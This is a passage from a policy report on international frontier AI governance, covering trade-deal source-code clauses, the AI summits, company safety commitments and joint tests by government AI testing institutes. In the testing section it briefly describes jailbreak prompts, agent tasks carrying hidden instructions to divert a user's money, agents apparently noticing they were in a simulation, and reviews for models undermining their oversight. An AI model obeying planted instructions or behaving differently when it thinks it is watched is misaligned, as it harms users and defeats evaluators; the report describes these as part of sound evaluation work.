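None of the enforcement articles that CCIA quotes provides for an independent panel. A government that thinks its partner has broken the agreement should consult first "when practicable", and can then act under its own law. For a small exporter, the main risk is higher American tariffs. The Bangladeshi deal explicitly allows the United States to restore the "reciprocal" tariff it announced in April 2025. IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has since struck those tariffs down, but the deals leave room for other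 kinds. Each agreement takes effect only after both governments finish their domestic procedures and notify each other, so signing alone does not bind either government to the clause.

Some of the deals also make it riskier for a partner to turn to another forum. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult the United States before they sign a digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Guatemala signs one with "certain countries", the United States may end the whole deal. IELP Blog describes this as an attempt to use one set of international agreements to constrain another, mainly because of China. An agreement on AI safety would probably not count as a digital trade agreement, though it might if it also regulated the sale of AI services across borders.

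### Trade secrets and room to regulate

Companies have good reasons to want the clause. A government that collects source code can pass it to a local competitor or fail to protect it from theft. In late 2014, China's banking regulator adopted rules that would have made companies selling computer equipment to banks hand over source code. It suspended the rules the next year after foreign protests. CCIA argues that the clause also stops regulators from using licences and certificates to push foreign firms to use local technology.

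*USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports the clause because it protects intellectual property from forced disclosure, but argues that the digital chapter has too many gaps. It criticizes the procurement exemption, saying governments can use it to get around binding rules, such as those on where companies store data. For the health ministry in the example, that exemption is the simplest legal route to an inspection.

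There is also a safety argument for the clause, because protecting models from theft is one of the main frontier safety norms. If forty governments each held a copy of a frontier model's weights, a thief would need to break into only the worst-protected one. A regulator can learn a good deal by testing a model on the developer's computers, without holding a copy.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues against the USMCA's source code clause in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025). It says that an exception for specific investigations gives redress only after someone has documented harm, and that regulators may be unable to justify an investigation until they have seen the code. It also says that the clause limits independent audits.

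The first objection seems a little too strong. Article 19.16 mentions inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and it does not require harm to come first. A regulator could reasonably inspect one model before a hospital adopts it. The word "specific" is a bigger obstacle to a rule that every developer must open its code before every release, and frontier safety proposals often involve routine checks of that kind. The point about independent audits is stronger, because it is unclear whether regulators can share what they receive.

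A larger worry is that nobody knows which tests regulators will need in 2030. Evaluators now learn most of what they know about a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. If researchers find reliable ways to detect hidden dangerous behaviour by examining a model's weights, governments may want the access that the newer clauses seem to bar. A partner could ask for an amendment, but the United States would have to agree. Malaysia and Cambodia can also leave their deals on about six months' notice, but they would put their tariff terms at risk.

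All ten deals also limit discrimination against American digital products or services. This could restrict testing, because a safety rule that applied only to the most capable models would fall largely on American companies. The texts don't specify whether "discriminate" refers to a measure's purpose or its effect, a question raised on IELP Blog. Of the nine deals the blog compared, only Malaysia's has a footnote affirming the right to regulate in the public interest.

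Many of the partners must also admit American goods without further *conformity assessment*, the checks that show a product complies with the rules, if the goods meet American or international standards. This might prevent extra testing of a medical device that contains AI. A model that people use over the internet is probably a service, so the rule would not apply to it.

### Which forum got there first?

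Trade negotiators addressed access to source code before the AI safety forums did. The three North American governments signed the USMCA in November 2018, five years before the first AI safety summit, and are unlikely to have meant to settle how anyone would audit a frontier model. The newer deals are harder to explain as an oversight, because by October 2025 governments had been discussing access to models for two years, and the negotiators still chose broader wording with no exception for AI safety.

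The clause is fairly narrow. It restricts one way of examining a model, which is looking inside it as a condition of market entry. It has little effect on incident reports, published safety frameworks and most tests of behaviour, although the phrase "proprietary knowledge" could cause disputes about how much technical detail a report must contain.

No government is publicly known to have abandoned an audit of a frontier model because of one of these clauses. A March 2026 IELP Blog post on the digital terms more generally reported no litigation and described their practical effect as unclear. This is only weak reassurance because few governments outside the largest powers have tried to inspect a frontier model. A small ministry might also drop the idea of an audit after a lawyer warned it about tariffs, and no legal case would result.

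El Salvador signed its trade deal with the United States a few months before it co-chaired the UN's first Dialogue on AI. If a later Dialogue recommended that governments examine every frontier model's code and weights before release, the recommendation would not be binding. Once the trade deal is in force, El Salvador would risk American tariffs by following that recommendation.

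## The AI summits and the G7 code of conduct

The source code clause came to cover frontier AI through tariff negotiations, but a series of summits has dealt with frontier AI directly since 2023. Each summit's host government draws up the guest list, picks the themes and leads the drafting. The guest list has grown a great deal since the first summit, so we can check whether the safety language weakened as the list grew.

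### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the EU signed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models through deliberate misuse or loss of human control. The declaration committed them to little beyond sharing evidence and developing their own policies.

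A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI developers. China was absent, along with every African and Latin American country that had signed the declaration.

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced two main texts. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, agreeing to work towards a network of government testing institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. China signed neither text. The ministers described in some detail how a model might help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving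 people or copying itself. They planned to have proposals on thresholds for such risks ready before the next summit.

France invited far more governments to Paris in February 2025, and participants came from over 100 countries. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's published list. Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. A paragraph on trust and safety praises the first two summits and promises more work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information, but it doesn't mention thresholds.

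The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. The British government complained that it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did too little on national security. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

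India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, again with more than 100 countries. This time the United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) initially reported 86 countries and two international organizations as signatories, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations. The signatories endorsed secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments.

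### Did wider attendance weaken the language?

A simple comparison suggests that it did:

| Text | Countries that signed, besides the EU | Uses of the word "frontier" | Most serious danger described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 | 8 | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 | 2 | None in particular |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | 12 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight |
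| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 0 | Threats to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 at first | 0 | None |

The New Delhi row is based on the 10 February revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety" either, though it mentions the security of AI systems. Daily Sabah quotes the final declaration's sentence on secure AI, which is identical to the draft's.

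Attendance explains this pattern less well than the table suggests. At Seoul, the smaller group signed the vaguer text, though that may be partly because leaders often leave details to ministers. Still, a fairly mixed group of 27 governments, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, accepted the most specific safety language of the series.

Most of the countries on the Paris list had also been involved in the earlier summits. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris too, so most of the original group accepted both the warning about catastrophe and a statement without it. Of the 36 that signed in Paris but not at Bletchley, 21 were EU members, which the EU had represented at Bletchley, and two more, Mexico and New Zealand, had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The other 13, including Norway, Monaco and the Vatican, were new, and they probably did not force France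 to drop the subject of catastrophe.

France's own priorities are a better explanation. Officials called the event the "AI Action Summit" in the Seoul texts of May 2024, well before the American government changed. In the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), trust in AI is one of five topics, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The French government also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment.

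The change in American policy in January 2025 is a poor explanation for the removal of safety language from the Paris summit statement. If France had been trying to win over the new administration, it would presumably also have removed "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the statement's title and were reportedly among the words the administration disliked most.

It fits New Delhi much better. The draft of 10 February contains neither of those words. It recognizes the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and uses "voluntary" ten times in about three pages. A government that wanted an American signature would write roughly this. But India also had its own reasons to avoid new duties, and without the earlier drafts we can't tell who asked for which words.

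Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, saying the text was too vague on governance and security, but then signed one in New Delhi that was at least as vague. Either British policy changed or the stated reason was not the main one. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions earlier reports that Britain would stay out after the United States raised concerns about the wording.

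Wider attendance may still have contributed, since many of the later signatories care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. In September 2026, Nigeria's vice president told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). But Nigeria had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul. A government's willingness to sign safety language seems to depend a good deal on who is hosting and what else is on offer.

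### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. Four more joined later, including the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it, and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. For example, a company might set the threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If a model reaches the threshold and no safeguards can bring the risk below it, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish, before the Paris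 summit, a safety framework explaining all this.

These promises drew largely on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Companies also supplied much of the text of TRIPS, but at Seoul they were writing their own duties rather than other people's.

The commitments give a special role to "home governments", the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Companies should take their advice on thresholds and may share with them details that are too sensitive to publish. The twenty companies come from only six countries: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Other governments might count as "trusted actors" and see the same details, but companies don't have to treat them that way. Kenya, which signed the ministers' statement, has no frontier developer to supervise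 and would mostly have to rely on what the companies publish.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The deadline probably helped, since over half of the twelve announced theirs in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. But neither had Mistral, IBM or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, though IBM had summarized its existing practices.

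Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores don't measure compliance, because the companies did not promise at Seoul to meet other industries' standards. But they had promised to define how much risk they would tolerate, and all twelve scored below 25% on that. Many also said only that they "may consider" pausing in a dangerous situation, which makes it hard to prove that they broke a commitment.

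The promise to stop has since weakened. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed nine companies using evidence up to June 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The text agreed at Seoul has no such exception, though the position is understandable for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework two years after signing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

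Companies have also moved from making voluntary frontier safety promises at international summits to making them to their home government. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on independent audits and stronger internal controls in September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. All six had signed the Seoul commitments. The newer promise may prove stricter, but the companies made it to one government, which will have the most say in whether they keep it.

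### The G7 code and the countries that joined later

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started work on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It named the effort after Hiroshima, where its leaders met that May. The seven governments and the EU finished the code that October, just before the Bletchley summit. Its recommendations for companies include testing models before and after release, reporting what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. The code is voluntary and sets no threshold at which a company must stop.

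In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for other governments that supported the code. It had 49 members at the start, including the G7 and the EU. The rest endorsed a text that was already six months old. Some were EU members and had been able to influence the European position, but the others had no part in the drafting. Joining requires almost nothing of a government, because the code is addressed to companies, and a country with no leading developers has little to apply.

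The Seoul leaders' declaration, signed three weeks later, welcomed the Friends Group and supported putting the code into practice. All the G7 countries signed it, along with Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, so the code's second endorsement came mostly from the governments that wrote it.

The G7 asked the OECD to build a reporting system for the code, and the system opened in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire on seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organizations had filed reports by September 2025, many of them Japanese companies that do not build frontier models. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

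A foreign regulator can at least read these reports for free and compare the companies' answers to the same questions, which is useful to a ministry with two officials. But the companies describe their own practices and the OECD does not audit them, so the regulator still has to trust what they say.

The reporting system has also spread beyond the G7. Companies made a new set of pledges at New Delhi, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* says they are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, which India had no part in designing. Using an existing system saves companies from filling in another form, and in this way a club's text can become standard practice without anyone imposing it.

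### What hosting gave India

The host's main advantage is that it has the draft first, and the others have to react quickly. Before the Paris summit, EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments. The final version arrived on 4 February. The process for New Delhi was faster. An agenda of the Council of the European Union (2026) lists permission for the European Commission to start discussing the text on 28 January. The revised draft followed on 10 February, and by 13 February the Council was circulating the version for endorsement.

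Sixteen days is enough for the Commission, which has specialists and a standing committee of 27 governments to consult. The two officials in the small ministry from the earlier example would have had to read the draft, get a position from their minister and find allies in that time, on top of their other work. Nobody has published a similar timetable for governments outside the EU, so some may have seen the text earlier or had no chance to comment. Many small states that signed were probably accepting a text that others had written.

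India used its position to shift attention away from safety, which was not a core theme, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They instead promised to publish anonymized data on how people use AI, which would help governments study its effects on jobs, and to improve testing in different languages and cultures.

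The pledge on languages matters for safety as well as inclusion, because tests in English alone can miss dangers in other languages. Ministers at Seoul had already recognized the need for tests that consider linguistic diversity, but India got developers to make a pledge on it. This is the clearest case in the summit series of a government outside the G7 shaping what companies agree to do. It is too early to know whether the companies will keep the pledge, and it lets them decide which languages and dangers to test.

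India also gained in ways that had little to do with rules. DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the company pledges as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as big on investment but "thinner on binding commitments". During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains.

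A smaller host might not have done so well. Hosting gave India control of the agenda, but its market probably helped to bring in the companies. India has an enormous number of AI users and a growing technology industry, so developers had good commercial reasons to attend and sign something.

Switzerland will provide a better comparison when it hosts the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has a small market and none of the leading developers, but it has many diplomats and experience running negotiations. The summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", could include frontier safety but doesn't guarantee it. If the Swiss resume the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on thresholds and the United States signs, that would be good evidence that the host's agenda matters more than the number of participants.

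## The network of government testing institutes

If ministers in Geneva agree on a threshold for frontier models, it will have little effect until someone chooses the test, sets the passing score and decides how much of the model the tester may see. Much of the shared work on these choices happens in a network of government testing institutes with only ten members.

### A limit depends on its test

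Suppose a government bars the release of any model that can solve half of a set of hacking exercises. In work published in July 2025, British, Australian and EU testers gave two AI models two such sets, the benchmarks Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model solved over half of Intercode with a budget of 125,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. With a slightly larger budget, both models solved only about 5% of Cybench. The first model would therefore be barred if the government tested it on Intercode, but not if it used Cybench. Of everything the testers varied, the choice of benchmark affected the results most.

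The government would also have to say how many attempts a model gets. The testers ran each task ten times, and the same model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. If one success is enough, as it might be for an attacker who can keep trying, all 45 count as solved. Averaging the ten attempts gives a lower score, so this choice can also move the legal limit.

### Ten members and a new name

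The network grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. No Latin American country is a member, and neither is China or India.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its joint tests had mostly been about how to measure, though dropping "safety" can look like a retreat.

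The members' resources differ greatly. Britain started the forerunner of its institute with £100 million in 2023, while Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no public record of dedicated computing power.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The points include that evaluators should have a clear objective, publish enough for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages and cultures. The members did not agree on how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, or on how flexible a standard reporting template should be.

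The institutes completed their first best-practice guide around a meeting in Seoul in July. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full capabilities, and keeping records. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds most notably on a publication from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US testing institute. In February, NIST (2026) had said that the emerging consensus reflected many of its institute's efforts, including a draft on benchmark testing. It added that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", as one would expect of any government's representatives.

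An American draft helped shape a guide that evaluators in other countries may adopt. Singapore, Canada and France also contributed, each publishing a paper on one of the open questions. The French paper is probably the most useful to a small institute. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with a light test and testing further only if it finds something.

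### Three joint tests

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint test, a proof of concept, in November 2024, according to *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by Singapore's institute, SG AISI. They tested one of Meta's Llama models on three benchmarks. On a test of general knowledge, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

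*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, more ambitious test, in which the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

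Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Reading the answers produced some of the more useful findings. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model might warn the user about a harmful request and then give partial instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals tended to be indirect, because a blunt one would be impolite. Scoring that checks only for a plain "no" could easily misclassify them.

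The third test, published in July 2025, was about *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Alongside the hacking exercises, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Some requests were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction, perhaps to send the user's money to a stranger. In those cases, the agent was supposed to do the job and ignore the instruction.

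The better model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. Under a rule requiring 50%, the better model would have been approved in some languages and rejected in others.

These scores don't measure safety alone. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realize it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real money. Seah and colleagues warn that the samples were small, with a single run for each model and language, and present the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods.

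The testing exposed a serious problem with automated scoring. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, they treated moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on such a judge to save staff time could get its worst results in the languages for which it has the fewest alternatives.

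### Who designed the tests

Adan and colleagues went through the published records of all three exercises and coded what each member did:

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Recorded part in the agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Led the work on fraud and leaks, ran those tests and wrote the scoring guides |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Led the hacking tests and their statistical analysis |
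| United States | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Checked English scores; translated and analysed Japanese |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Ran hacking tests; proposed extra measures |
| France | 0 | 1 | Added tasks; tried another model and another scoring prompt |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Tested models of different sizes and settings |
| EU | 0 | 1 | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translated and analysed Farsi; helped analyse the hacking tests |
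| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Wrote fraud tasks; translated and analysed Kiswahili; helped analyse the hacking tests |

The joint report credits only Singapore and Britain with leading the agent test, but the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, which tested agents, they also wrote ten of the roughly eighty fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own software, and all participants scored them using its guides. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to run the tests again or to keep using them.

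They see this as a gap in control that more resources on the same terms would not close. The evidence is suggestive, but Canada is rich and also has no recorded model runs, so income cannot be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen to specialize in languages, and a published report may leave out some of the smaller participants' work.

Singapore's record is the best evidence so far that a state can shape AI testing without a large market or a leading developer. It led all three joint exercises by supplying staff, software and scoring guides that the others needed. Small states gain influence at the UN in a similar way, by becoming experts on a narrow subject. Singapore's influence is limited to testing methods, though, and the joint exercises gave it no say in whether a developer releases a model.

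Some of the test design came from organizations that did not take part in the testing. The United States took no part in the agent test, but the testers used a version of Cybench that its institute had built. In the language test, all 251 English prompts on jailbreaking, out of 699 prompts in total, came from a set made by Meta, which develops AI models. The institutes had good reason to use existing material, since writing and checking hundreds of prompts takes time, but this meant that a developer helped decide what the test treated as a jailbreak.

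### Who sees a model before release

The first two joint tests used models that anyone could download. Testing a model before its release requires an agreement with the developer, and few governments have one.

The American institute has the most access to unreleased models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to MLex's *US CAISI enters pre-deployment agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. The arrangement is voluntary, and Meta was not among the five companies. Britain's institute has also tested unreleased models, including OpenAI's o1 and a new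 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it examined jointly with the American institute in late 2024.

Early access to a finished model may no longer be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught recent incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A developer may use a model internally long before selling it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a tester who sees only the final product cannot check how the company behaved while building it.

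Developers have started to give some outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

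In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A foreign regulator who reads the assessment gets an informed opinion from people who saw the evidence, but has little means of checking it.

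On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

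All four groups began in the United States or Britain. The companies chose them, and they are not accountable to any government. A minister in a country with no testing agreement can benefit from their published work but cannot ask them to examine a local danger, such as a model helping with mobile-money fraud in Kiswahili.

### Testing and incident capacity elsewhere

Many countries could do little with access if they had it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in November 2026 that many of them lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere or to prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There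 are about 25 low-income countries, so at least about three-quarters of them have no team. These teams would have to respond if a model that passed its tests abroad helped someone break into a hospital network.

Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa between 2022 and 2025, and all of them relied on temporary resources such as research grants or free credits from technology companies. The credits are a particular problem for an evaluator because a company could decline to renew them after a critical result. None of the projects had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

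Lack of hardware is only part of the explanation. A team led by the University of Barcelona used one ordinary graphics card to test an AI system on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African partners collected the scans, while the Spanish team designed the method and did the analysis. South African universities, by contrast, built and tested a collection of tweets in five languages with their own computers and some paid cloud services. These projects were far smaller than an evaluation of a frontier model, but they suggest that a modest institute with trained staff and steady funding could do useful work in its own languages.

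### What non-members inherit

One argument for a small expert group is speed. The network published three joint tests within nine months of its first meeting, while the UN held its first Dialogue on AI a year after the third test. Negotiators from 193 states would probably have struggled even to agree on a list of harmful prompts. The network also published awkward findings, such as its warning about AI judges, which could keep a ministry from buying an automated system that fails in its own language.

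That pace did not last. Adan and colleagues found no further joint test by October 2026, when the models tested in the first three were far behind the frontier. Members met, wrote papers and finished the guide, which may help evaluators everywhere, but a small membership doesn't guarantee up-to-date tests.

A small group can also lock in choices that suit its members. For example, the agent test covered Telugu and Hindi although no Indian institute took part, and the judges did badly in both languages. Indian reviewers might have noticed the problem sooner or designed the scoring differently, though there is no way to know. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and run models directly. This would slow an exercise and require the larger institutes to share computing power, but it would show whether Kenya's limited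 role was a choice.

The inherited choices do limited harm for now because no joint test sets a threshold that a developer must meet. They will matter more if governments write the network's guide into contracts or laws.

There is little evidence so far that anyone outside the network has used its results. Singapore, a network member, drew on the agent test for a later exercise on data leaks, described in SG AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. No non-member government is publicly known to have based a test or rule on the joint exercises.

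Countries outside the network could use its language test fairly easily, because the institutes put the prompts and measures on Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software. Tanzania, for instance, is not a member but has tens of millions of Kiswahili speakers. Its regulator could download the Kiswahili prompts, try them on a model that local hospitals want to use, and have Tanzanian reviewers score the answers. It would start with the network's five types of harm, but could add others or change the scoring. It would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

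## Regional and national rules that reach other countries

The testing network's guides do not bind developers, but the EU has begun to give the network's work some legal weight. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, companies that list a model's possible dangers must take into account information from outside bodies that the EU's regulator has endorsed for this purpose, such as the network. A view that ten governments agreed on could therefore affect how a company assesses a model it sells worldwide.

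### How a large market exports a rule

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two ways European rules can spread. Companies may follow them outside the EU without being legally required to, or other legislatures may adopt similar laws.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", set out the conditions under which companies spread a market's rule to other countries. The market must be too valuable to abandon, and its government must be willing to adopt strict rules and able to enforce them. Companies must be unable to escape the rule by moving their offices, as when it applies to anyone who sells to local customers. Finally, following one practice everywhere must be cheaper than keeping two.

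An example with invented numbers illustrates the last condition. Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in the EU, and an EU rule requires it to spend €30 million building a safeguard that stops its AI from helping hackers. The developer will build the safeguard to keep its EU revenue. Using it worldwide would cost another €10 million in computing and lost sales, while maintaining a second version without it would cost €25 million, so the developer uses the safeguard everywhere. If customers elsewhere disliked it so much that worldwide use cost €60 million, the developer would give them the version without it.

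The answer varies from one safety norm to another:

| Duty | Can the developer limit it to one market? | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Hardly, if it sells the same model everywhere | A model with some of its faults already fixed |
| Protecting the weights | No, because a thief needs only one copy | The same protection |
| Publishing a safety framework | No | A document that anyone can read |
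| Reporting incidents to a regulator | Yes | Nothing, unless the regulator or developer shares the report |
| Giving a regulator access to the model | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Delaying a release | Yes, by blocking users in that market | Earlier access to a model that may be riskier |

Other countries therefore get much of the protection but little of the information, and no say in what the developer tests for.

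Legislatures can copy a foreign law even when these conditions aren't met. They need a text that suits them and a reason to act, and companies that already comply elsewhere may not object much. But a copied law works only if the regulator in the adopting country can enforce it.

### Who wrote the EU's code

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU AI Act gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models four main duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

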